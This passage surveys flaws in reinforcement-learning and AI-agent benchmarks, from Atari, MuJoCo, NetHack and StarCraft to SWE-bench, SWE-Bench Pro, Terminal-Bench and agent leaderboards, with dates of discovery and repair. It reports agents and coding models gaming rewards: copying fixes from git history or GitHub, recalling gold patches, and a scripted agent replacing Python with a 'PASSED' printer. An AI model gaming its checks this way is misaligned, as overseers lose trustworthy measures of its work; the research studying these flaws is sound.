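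They found this in January 2024 while building agents whose reasoning a person can follow. Such an agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. It calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and chooses its move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers. The tree for Pong tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

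Ordinary neural networks have no decision tree to inspect, so the researchers altered the game. In one version, the opponent was invisible but kept playing normally. Networks trained on normal Pong had averaged 16.4 points, against −20.7 for random play. With the opponent hidden, they did no better than random. The agents with decision trees failed in the same way. In another version, the opponent stopped moving after each return, so its paddle no longer showed where the ball was.

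The researchers also retrained the decision-tree agents without any information about the opponent. These agents averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong and could also play the version with the hidden opponent. The original agents could therefore have won without using the opponent's paddle. The paddle was just easier to learn from, and nothing in the normal game penalised them for using it.

All of these agents had trained with sticky actions. Sticky actions had stopped agents from relying on memorised sequences, but they did not prevent this shortcut, because delaying an action does not weaken the link between the opponent and the ball.

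Researchers had been making saliency maps of Pong agents for years without discovering the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues' maps of their own networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, much as Weitkamp's had. Such maps show that the opponent's paddle affects the agent's decision, but not why. The agent could be watching the paddle in order to shoot past it, as a good player would, or using it to work out where the ball is.

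*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) had already warned about such maps. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, strong agents open a tunnel and send the ball through it. The map for one agent lit up at the tunnel, as if the agent were aiming there. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the bright area did not move with it. In both games, finding out what the agent was using meant changing the game and seeing what happened.

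### HackAtari

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) investigated how many other Atari agents depend on shortcuts like the one found in Pong. They built HackAtari, a set of more than 224 altered versions of ALE games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. For example, it freezes the opponent in Pong by overwriting the opponent's paddle position with the previous one whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent.

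The main test covered 17 games and 32 variants. It used agents trained with six common methods, plus several that receive lists of objects or simplified pictures, all trained only on the normal games. Most of the variants should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. For example, in one variant of Freeway the cars stand still while the player's chicken crosses the road, and in one variant of Frostbite the ice floes stay in line.

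To check that the variants were no harder, the researchers recruited 128 people online (134 by another count in the paper). Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal game and a variant for 15 minutes each. The study covered 15 games with one variant each. Scores rose from the normal game to the variant in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

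The agents did much worse. IMPALA, the most robust of the six common methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other five lost even more overall. The results for Pong with a frozen opponent were:

| Training method | Normal Pong | Opponent frozen |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

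Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's small drop is within the uncertainty of the measurements, so its agents seem to have been following the ball. The shortcut is therefore a common but not inevitable outcome of training on Pong, and a research group using IMPALA could have run this test and found nothing wrong.

Kangaroo's scoring is at fault, because the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more. HackAtari removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, which leaves a safe route to the top. The six methods averaged between 6,244 and 14,269 points in the normal game, but none averaged more than 81 in the safe version. Part of this drop was automatic because there were no monkeys left to punch, but the agents also collected hardly any of the points still available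 for the fruit and the joey. People scored higher in the safe version than in the normal game.

An agent's score can drop even if it was not using a shortcut. A network that has seen only one set of colours may fail to recognise a recoloured object, even if it has learned the right strategy. Some of the HackAtari results look like failures of this kind. In Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when the player's boxer turned red. In Breakout, it fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, but recolouring all the bricks did not lower the score.

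Blüml and colleagues reply that earlier studies made games harder, so a drop in performance could have reflected the added difficulty. People handle their variants at least as well as the original, and they argue that an agent which fails at them cannot have learned to choose its actions for the right reasons. This resolves the problem of difficulty, but perception could still explain the failures. People have a lifetime of practice at recognising things in different colours, so their success with a red boxer is little evidence of what the network had learned about boxing.

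The agents that receive lists of objects don't have to recognise anything from pixels. Colour changes barely affected them, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores considerably, so poor perception can't explain all of the drops. But an agent may fail in an unfamiliar situation without having relied on any particular cue, and the study does not identify such a cue for most of the games.

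The evidence for Pong is stronger. Freezing the opponent puts nothing new on the screen except an unusual combination of positions, and the decision tree shows which distance the agent was using. It makes sense to count the agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle as a dated shortcut, along with the monkeys in Kangaroo, and to treat the other HackAtari score drops as possible shortcuts, since nobody has yet traced their causes.

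### When each flaw entered and when someone reported it

The bugs in Q\*bert are as old as the cartridge, but as benchmark flaws they date, like the other cases, from the ALE's release:

| Flaw or regularity | In the ALE since | First known report in research |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to serve in Tennis | 2012 | 2012, in the ALE's own paper |
| Identical starts and predictable games | 2012 | 2015 |
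| Endless enemy deaths in Q\*bert | 2012 | February 2018; players knew of it earlier |
| Blinking cubes in Q\*bert | 2012 | February 2018; at least one player had met it earlier |
| Monkeys worth more than the rescue in Kangaroo | 2012 | January 2024 at the latest |
| Opponent's paddle reveals the ball's height in Pong | 2012 | January 2024 |

The private message about Q\*bert could move one of the 2018 dates back to 2017, but only if it concerned the same bug. For Pong, the later date is a better choice than 2017, when Greydanus and colleagues reported that their agent had overfitted to its opponent. They blamed predictable movement, and sticky actions would have seemed to solve that problem while leaving the paddle cue in place.

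Lists of these cases often include CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent went round in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. The table omits it because it is not an Atari 2600 game.

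## Reward and physics faults in MuJoCo, NetHack and StarCraft tasks

Programmers wrote the scoring rules of Atari games for human players. In simulated robotics, researchers write the reward themselves and usually build the robot and its surroundings too, so they can introduce flaws in more places. The best-known simulated robotics tasks run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. These tasks first appeared in 2016 in Gym, OpenAI's library of training environments. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit, now maintains them in Gym's successor, Gymnasium, and estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them.

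### What the MuJoCo tasks reward

In each task the policy controls a simulated body. Ant has four legs, Walker2d has two and can move only in a vertical plane, and Humanoid has a torso, two arms and two legs. At every step the policy chooses how much torque (turning force) to apply at each joint. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* gives the reward for one step as

reward = healthy bonus + 1.25 × v − 0.1 × ‖a‖² − contact cost.

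Here v is the forward speed in metres per second and a is the list of 17 torques, so the third term penalises effort. The healthy bonus is 5 points if the torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground. The contact cost penalises hard impacts and equals the squared contact forces times 5 × 10⁻⁷, up to a limit. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time, and ends early if the robot falls.

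Under this formula, a Humanoid that stands still for a whole episode earns about 5,000 points for staying upright. It would have to run at 4 metres per second to earn the same amount again for moving.

The tasks have gone through six versions:

| Version | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2016 | First release |
| 1 | Soon after | Corrected configuration errors, longer episodes |
| 2 | 2018 | Newer interface to MuJoCo |
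| 3 | 2018 | Users could adjust the reward |
| 4 | 2022 | Move to the open-source MuJoCo from Google DeepMind |
| 5 | 2024 | Repairs to rewards and robot models |

A test release of Gymnasium on 13 February 2024 already contained version 5 (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Release Notes*, 2024). The full release followed on 8 October (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Release Notes*, 2026).

A task's version number does not always identify it exactly. Gym's developers slightly changed the Humanoid robot in release 0.21 of the library but kept the task's version numbers. The documentation now warns that training results from before and after that release are not comparable.

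### The walker with one slippery foot

In versions 2, 3 and 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5, released in October 2024, sets both to 1.9. The Farama Foundation says the right foot now slides less and takes more force to move. The fault lasted about six years, or longer if the first two versions also had it. Someone described it in a GitHub issue before the repair, so it was first reported by October 2024 at the latest.

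The reward still depended on moving forward, so the unequal feet did not let a policy score without walking. A policy could have learned to drag its slippery foot, but learned gaits often look odd, so a slight limp would hardly have made anyone suspicious. Comparisons between training methods were also fair as long as both methods used the same version, so researchers could compare scores without knowing that the task had become walking on uneven feet.

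The Farama Foundation describes how the repair affects the foot but gives no figures for its effect on scores. Anyone could have found the fault without training an agent, by comparing the two friction values in the file that describes the robot.

### A bonus for fallen robots

In the MuJoCo tasks Ant, Walker2d and Humanoid, the healthy bonus should stop when the robot falls. Until version 5, the reward function added it on every step, whether or not the robot was healthy. The Farama Foundation lists the fix in its notes but does not identify the version that introduced the fault, so the fault may date from 2016.

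With the default settings, an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so a fallen robot could collect the bonus only for the step on which it fell. If an untrained Humanoid falls on its 20th step, it receives 100 bonus points under the old rule and 95 under the new one. A robot that stays up for the whole episode receives 5,000 under both. No policy could gain by falling, since it would lose the bonus for every remaining step.

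The Farama Foundation nevertheless reports that the repair led to faster learning. This is probably because the robot used to receive the same bonus on the step where it fell as on any other step, so the policy could learn that falling was bad only from the rewards it missed afterwards. Withholding the bonus as soon as the robot falls gives a clearer signal. If this explanation is right, the fault slowed training without giving any policy a shortcut.

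The rule that ends the episode does much more to prevent shortcuts. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Batra and colleagues (2024), who removed the height limit from the humanoid task. They wanted to collect as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The researchers had not expected any gait in which both feet almost never touched the ground. In the standard task nobody would see this gait, because the episode would end when the robot fell.

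### Contact forces that were always zero

The contact cost stopped working because MuJoCo, from version 2.0, calculated certain contact forces only if the robot's model included sensors that needed them. The Gym tasks kept reading the forces from the same place in memory, which now held only zeros.

The user pratikac (2019) noticed this quickly, reporting on 20 June 2019 in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 of the 111 numbers the policy receives about the ant were always zero, even though the ant was standing on the ground. The report included a short program that moved the ant at random and printed the size of the forces. Another user traced the problem to an entry in MuJoCo's changelog and pointed out that it also altered the rewards in Ant and Humanoid.

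GitHub's entry numbers give a rough estimate of how long the fault went undetected. A maintainer suspected that change number 1401 had introduced it, and the report was number 1541. Over the following two and a half years, the tracker grew by about 33 entries a month. At that rate, the fault had been in Gym for about four months when pratikac reported it.

The repair took much longer. In November 2019 the maintainer decided to keep Gym's robot tasks on the older MuJoCo, although one user had objected that the tasks would then miss out on new features, such as simulating objects that bend. The team treated the issue as closed without changing the tasks.

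One user in the same thread worried that a paper might show method Y beating method X on MuJoCo 2.0, although X would still win on the older engine. Another replied that comparisons on the same engine were still valid but that comparisons across engines were pointless. A third pointed out that the task version and the MuJoCo version were independent. Readers of a paper that reports results on "Ant-v2" therefore can't tell from that name whether the simulated ant could sense contact with the ground.

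In a second GitHub thread, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a maintainer closed another report of the zeros and referred to an older issue. Users objected because the contact forces were part of the reward, and one of them posted code that restored it.

JamesKCS (2022) reported the fault again in February, in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, after running 10 million random steps without seeing any contact forces. JamesKCS argued that the earlier issues should not have stayed closed, since the installation instructions now specified MuJoCo 2.1. Another user offered a modified copy of Gym, but it also produced only zeros in a test of 100,000 steps. The forces appeared when JamesKCS went back to MuJoCo 1.5.

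Version 4, released later that year, could calculate the forces again, but Ant left them out by default. According to the GitHub release notes for Gym 0.24.0, including them had significantly worsened performance. In Humanoid, the contact cost was still always zero.

The reason for leaving Ant's contact forces off by default turned out to be mistaken. In December 2022, in an exchange reproduced in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a user pointed out that the developers had compared two ants with different reward functions. Only the ant that received the contact forces had the contact cost subtracted from its reward. A maintainer agreed, apologised and promised to run new experiments. Both maintainers in the exchange thought that a note in the documentation would be enough and that the tasks did not need a version 5.

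The reward formula suggests that the contact cost could explain only a small drop in the score. Farama Foundation's *Ant* lists 78 force values, each limited to between −1 and 1, and a weight of 0.0005 on the sum of their squares. The cost therefore cannot exceed 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 points per step, or 39 points in a full 1,000-step episode. Ant counts as solved at a score of 6,000. If switching on the forces lowered the score by more than 39 points, the rest of the drop must have come from a change in how the ant learned, perhaps because it had many more inputs to process.

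Version 5 made the contact cost part of the standard reward in both tasks in October 2024, five years and three months after the first report. That date is a better measure of how long the fault remained in use than the decision of November 2019, because JamesKCS's experience shows that people were still training on the zeros in 2022. Counting the 2019 decision as the repair would give a lag of only five months.

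### Which faults a learner could use

None of these faults offered a large reward for doing the wrong thing:

| Fault | Effect on the reward | Possible gain for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal feet in Walker2d | None directly | Only by adapting its gait |
| Bonus on the step of a fall | One extra bonus per episode | None, because falling forfeits later bonuses |
| No contact cost in Ant | At most 39 points per episode | Slight, by landing harder |

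These faults are specification flaws in the reward or the simulator, but only the missing contact cost comes close to being a reward shortcut. It let a robot hit the ground harder without a penalty, though the robot would still have to walk to earn a high score.

These faults may have survived partly because policies gained little from them. A policy that exploits a large loophole often behaves strangely, and someone may notice it on video, whereas one trained with the wrong friction value just walks a little differently. The zeros in Ant were easier to spot because they were visible in the numbers without training a policy.

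Faults in collision detection can have much stronger effects. In Pusher, a robot arm has to push a small cylinder to a target. The GitHub thread *Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4* reports that, from MuJoCo 3.0.0 onwards, the arm could pass through the cylinder. A user discovered this by watching videos of a trained policy on different versions of the engine. MuJoCo's developers attributed the fault to the task's own model, and a Gymnasium maintainer tried making the cylinder heavier. By then, the test release of version 5 was already out. The maintainers normally avoid changing a released version, but they thought this bug was serious enough for an exception.

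The fault in Pusher made the task harder, so training did not push policies toward it. A similar fault in a maze creates a shortcut. In *Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, abagaria reported that an ant could pass through the maze's walls. The training method rewarded the ant for reaching unfamiliar situations. At first the ant rarely passed through a wall, but it learned to do so more and more reliably.

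MuJoCo also provided the physics for a game of hide-and-seek in which Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams against each other. According to Dharna and colleagues, the early version had no outer boundary. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it, and the seekers never caught them. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area.

The seekers later climbed onto boxes and "surfed" on them to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because agents could move themselves without touching the ground. The hiders also learned to press ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use them.

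The hide-and-seek researchers wanted to see what strategies would emerge, so they had good reason to watch the agents play. Most users of Walker2d wanted to compare training methods and needed only the final score. The hide-and-seek tricks were also much easier to notice than a difference in friction. Both explanations fit the known cases, which are too few to distinguish between them.

### The hallucinated Oracle in NetHack

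NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. The player has to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon that is different in every game, then carry it back to the surface. Researchers have trained agents on it since 2020 through the NetHack Learning Environment.

Winning NetHack is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so most researchers reward the game's score, which also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. This shortcut became known within about a year of the environment's release.

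A shortcut took longer to emerge in another task, where the agent must reach the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The agent has to fight, navigate and survive for a long time to get there, and earlier learning methods often failed.

In a method called Motif, Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in NetHack to train a reward model, a program that scores each situation in the game. Their agent learned from these scores as well as from the task itself, and it succeeded in 40% of its games, an unprecedented rate.

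When they looked at the games, they found that the agent was not going down to the Oracle at all. It stayed on the first level and went through these steps:

1. It searched for a monster called a yellow mold.
2. It killed the mold and ate it, which made its character hallucinate.
3. While the character hallucinated, every monster on the screen changed its appearance at random at each step.
4. Sooner or later, a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the task counted as solved.

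Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, so the game worked as intended. The flaw was in the verifier, which checked whether an Oracle symbol was next to the agent on the screen. During hallucination, a monster's symbol doesn't show its true identity. Checking that identity directly would have closed the shortcut.

Earlier algorithms had never found this shortcut. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the language model's preferences made their agent explore more thoroughly and so reach rare parts of the game. This is plausible because the shortcut has several steps and the first ones earn no task reward. An agent that explores mostly at random is unlikely to eat the right monster and then survive beside another one for long enough. But the explanation is speculative, as is the similar one for why an evolution strategy found the blinking cubes in Q\*bert.

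What an agent has learned before training can steer it towards a shortcut or away from it, so better exploration does not always lead to one. Dharna and colleagues also describe agents that had learned from videos of human players before OpenAI researchers trained them to play Minecraft. If an agent clicked an item in the recipe book and quickly closed the inventory, the item appeared there without the agent having made it. The item was useless, but the agent still received the reward. An agent that had learned from a broad collection of videos used this shortcut, while one that had learned from the first few minutes of many games did not. The researchers think the second agent already knew how to make simple tools properly and went on to earn the larger rewards that real tools make possible.

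Klissarov and colleagues first described the Oracle shortcut in a preprint in September 2023, a little over three years after the release of the NetHack Learning Environment. The Oracle task's verifier was tested less in that time than the number of users suggests. Most agents trained on the score, so their runs did not test it. Many of the agents that did train on the Oracle task earned almost no reward by any route, and a run that never triggers the verifier cannot show whether it can be fooled. For this task, the number of rewarded attempts would be a better measure of exposure than the number of years or papers.

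### Shields and boundaries in StarCraft

Samvelyan and colleagues released the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) in 2019. Its agents fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier or machine in an army, so the agents have to learn to cooperate, for example by attacking the same enemy together.

A reward for victory alone gives an agent little guidance during a battle, so the designers also rewarded damage to enemy units. Some units have a shield as well as health, and the reward counted damage to either. Units of the Protoss faction can regenerate their shields.

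Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to let enemies they could have killed recover their shields. If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 points of shield, killing it straight away earns the reward for 150 points of damage. If the agents instead stop before it dies and wait for the shield to recover, they can earn the reward for another 50 points, and then do the same again.

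The designers repaired this fault, but there was also one in the connection between the agents and the game. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalled that the rewards were rising and training seemed to be going as planned. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft II's own computer player then took over the army, and it was fairly good at winning.

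The designers changed the boundary so that the computer player could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues place this exploit after the repair of the shield reward, but Foerster's own account places it in the first experiments without the additional rewards for damage, so the order is uncertain. The designers discovered both shortcuts by watching the battles instead of relying on the reward. The computer player's involvement would have been particularly hard to detect from the scores, since the agents' side really was winning.

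A less obvious shortcut remained in the benchmark for more than three years. In *SMACv2*, published in December 2022, Ellis and colleagues trained policies that knew how much time had passed in a battle but not what was happening in it. These policies still won a substantial share of the battles on many of SMAC's maps, because battles on a given map always began in much the same way and a fixed series of commands often worked.

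This is the same kind of regularity that the Brute exploited in Atari games in 2015. Machado and colleagues published their remedy for the Atari games two years before SMAC came out. The new benchmark, SMACv2, varies the units and their starting positions between battles, so agents have to respond to what they see. Samvelyan and Foerster helped build it.

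## Flaws in coding and agent benchmarks since 2023

Researchers discovered shortcuts in the StarCraft and hide-and-seek tasks by watching their agents play. They have less to watch with coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands. A coding agent submits a change to a program, and few people read the changes that pass.

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, set the pattern for testing such agents. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. OpenAI describes the procedure in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024):

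1. The benchmark's makers pick an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project has since resolved, and restore the code to its state before the fix.
2. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code. Since 2024 the grading has taken place in a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the right software installed.
3. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests.
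4. The verifier runs tests from the project's own fix. Some of them failed before the fix and should now pass. Others passed all along and should still pass, which shows that the agent has not broken anything else.
5. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

The project's own fix is the gold patch, the reference against which people can compare the agent's work.

These tests can reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

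Tests can also accept incorrect work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a later benchmark that asks for a cache, a temporary store for data. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a model can take a reward shortcut and pass them all with a cache that never saves or returns anything.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's first review of SWE-bench looked mainly for tasks that could unfairly reject valid solutions. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 tasks, and three developers reviewed each task. They rated how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution, each on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem.

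Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the SWE-bench tasks they screened as too vague and 61.1% for unfair tests. Overall, 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening. In August 2024, OpenAI published 500 of the tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's best score with GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

Neither rating covered whether the tests would accept a wrong solution, and reviewers could mention that only in a free comment field. Dan and colleagues cite later studies in which wrong patches passed because the tests were too weak, and others in which the issue contained the solution.

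The best-known shortcut in SWE-bench was in the projects' version history, not the tests. The projects use Git, a program that stores each saved version of the code. The benchmark's makers had restored the files to a version from before the fix, but the repository still held later versions, including the fix. An agent could list the later changes and copy the answer.

Users reported this leak in September 2025, 23 months after the benchmark's release, or 13 months after the move to containers if the fault dates from then. The maintainers had written code to remove the later history and believed it was enough. They patched the leak, and one of them suggested that it had surfaced so late partly because only recent models seemed to exploit it. If so, most of the earlier runs were unlikely to expose the flaw, like the NetHack runs that never reached the Oracle.

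In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of Verified. It covered 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on a particular way of writing the fix, as in the pylint example.
- In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task did not mention. One task from the mathematics library SymPy described a single issue, but the tests came from a fix that had resolved three.
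- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The flawed tests in this audit "reject functionally correct submissions", in OpenAI's words, although papers that cite the audit disagree about which error it measured. OpenAI also chose tasks that models often failed, which points to the same error. Models usually pass tasks whose tests are weak enough to accept wrong fixes, so those tasks would not be among the frequent failures.

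The 59.4% also can't be applied to all of Verified, because the 138 tasks were the ones most likely to be unfair. It represents 82 tasks, so at least 82 of the full 500, or about 16%, are flawed. Three developers had already reviewed and approved each of those 82 tasks.

OpenAI found that when unfair tests require details that appear only in the original fix, remembering that fix could serve as a shortcut. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks.

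OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Each task adds human-written requirements to the original issue. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Dan and colleagues report that the new benchmark repeated the old leak, with containers that again held later commits (saved changes) containing the fix. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The StarCraft challenge had likewise repeated a known weakness of the Atari games, so publishing a fix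 for one benchmark does not reliably prevent the same flaw in the next.

Agents could also get the answers from the internet. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. It evidently used the shortcut on many tasks it could have solved anyway, so the number of copied answers overstates how much the shortcut raised its score.

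In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, less than five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these under human supervision and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

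This audit covered both kinds of error. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

Dan and colleagues released a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October 2026. Two audits by AI agents flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, about two hours for each flagged task. If an engineer changed a task's instructions, a second one who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve it from the new text. In all, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and retired 89, which left 642:

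| Defect | Repaired | Retired | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the task does not state | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Faulty grading script or container | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 | Wrong work passes |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
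| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The 480 tasks that were retired or repaired make up 66% of the benchmark, but this is not the share that was broken. Of the 200 flagged tasks, 89 were retired, 68 repaired and 43 left alone. The other 323 repaired tasks had not been flagged, and most only needed a change to their grading files, such as making a script run only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's.

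By this count, defects that fail correct work outnumber the rest by about seven to one (403 to 56, excluding miscellaneous cases). That ratio partly reflects how people look for defects. They have a reason to investigate when a strong agent fails a task, but a wrong fix that passes looks like any other success. One of the two audits also examined only failed attempts.

For every task, the original verifier ran in the same container the agent had just used, so an agent could leave the code unchanged, replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED", and receive full marks. Dan and colleagues demonstrated this with a scripted agent. The new version copies the agent's changes into a fresh container before grading them.

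After the repairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, so at most four of the 642 can still be impossible. But a high pass rate is no evidence that the tests reject wrong fixes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that an attacking model got wrong fixes past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks.

The known dates for the SWE-bench family are:

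| Flaw | Present since | First known report | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair tests in SWE-bench | October 2023 | August 2024 at the latest | Filtered out in Verified, August 2024 |
| Unfair tests left in Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 at the latest | None; OpenAI abandoned the benchmark |
| Later commits readable in SWE-bench | October 2023 or August 2024 | September 2025 | Soon after the report |
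| Flawed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | July 2026 at the latest | October 2026 |

### Terminal-Bench 2.0

A benchmark can have many flaws even if its makers searched for them before release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, such as compiling old software or cracking an archive's password, that an agent completes by typing commands. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tasks went through human review, auditing with language models and attempts to exploit the tests. Within months, the public issue trackers held more than 50 open defect reports.

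Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 tasks, almost a third of the set, and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 28 came from three sources:

- The Chinese AI developer Z.ai had identified 11 in an earlier audit.
- Public issues and proposed fixes accounted for 5.
- The new audit added 14.

These add up to 30 because two tasks appear in more than one source. The overlap is presumably between Z.ai's list and the public issues, since the other 14 were new. The new audit used the earlier reports as evidence, so the three searches were not independent.

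In the new audit, one AI agent gathered evidence about each task, another looked for defects, and a third checked the result by running the reference solution. Maintainers then decided what to change. The agents had flagged 20 of the 28 tasks (71.4%) that the maintainers eventually repaired. This rate probably overstates how well the agents detect defects, because their work helped determine which tasks were repaired.

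Some of the flaws were in the benchmark from the start, and others appeared later. In 16 tasks, the instructions and tests disagreed. One test required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions had not mentioned. Eight tasks had unsuitable containers or too little memory or time. Twelve broke after release because a software package, web page or online service they depended on had changed.

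According to the paper's list of tasks, 16 had only original flaws, 8 had only later ones and 4 had both. Detection latency for the later flaws should start on the day the outside software or page changed, just as it should start on the day of the update for a flaw that an update introduces.

A sound verifier can also start accepting wrong work if its environment later breaks. In one task about fitting text within a document's margins, a broken build left the verifier without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. The average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

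Most of the large changes in pass rates were increases. The pass rate for writing one file that works as both C and Python rose from 5% to 80%, because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Five tasks of this kind accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates among the repaired tasks.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and ranks by up to three places, but the overall order stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Anyone using the benchmark to tell strong agents from weak ones would have reached much the same conclusions without the flaws, and so had little reason to suspect them.

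### Grading errors in public leaderboards

A score can be wrong even if the task and its tests are sound. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed results from the published records of two leaderboards without running any agents. The two were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), built by researchers who had called for more rigorous testing of agents, and the leaderboard for τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

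The largest error on HAL concerned an airline benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The grader runs only after the agent transfers the customer to a human or the customer sends a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and HAL recorded these conversations as failures without grading them.

The grader had received 51% of the general-purpose agent's conversations and 98% of those from an agent program written for the benchmark. When Liu graded the rest under the same rules, the general-purpose agent's accuracy on the 41 tasks that involve the database rose from 30% to 43%, which eliminated the published 13-point gap between the two programs.

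Much of that gain depends on a lenient rule. On tasks that only require looking something up, the grader passes any conversation that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require changing the database, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%, and those extra passes were real successes that HAL had stored as failures.

Liu found three other errors:

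- **Cost:** HAL's software counted some model calls twice. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 showed exactly double the true usage and 46 showed the correct figure. A run listed at $149.98 had really cost $74.99.
- **Recorded actions:** To check an answer, the airline grader carries out the correct actions itself, and HAL saved these as if the agent had taken them. They appear in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records the agent had used no tools at all, but the record shows the complete correct sequence.
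- **Re-grading:** τ²-bench lets users score old conversations with newer grading software. In four files the software misread the type of agent and rebuilt the task without some of its tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed a result.

These errors are specification flaws rather than shortcuts that an agent learned, though a model trained on HAL's records would partly be learning from the grader's correct answers. They went undetected because the software did not stop with an error and each flaw produced a believable number, such as a failure rate of 70% or a bill of $150.

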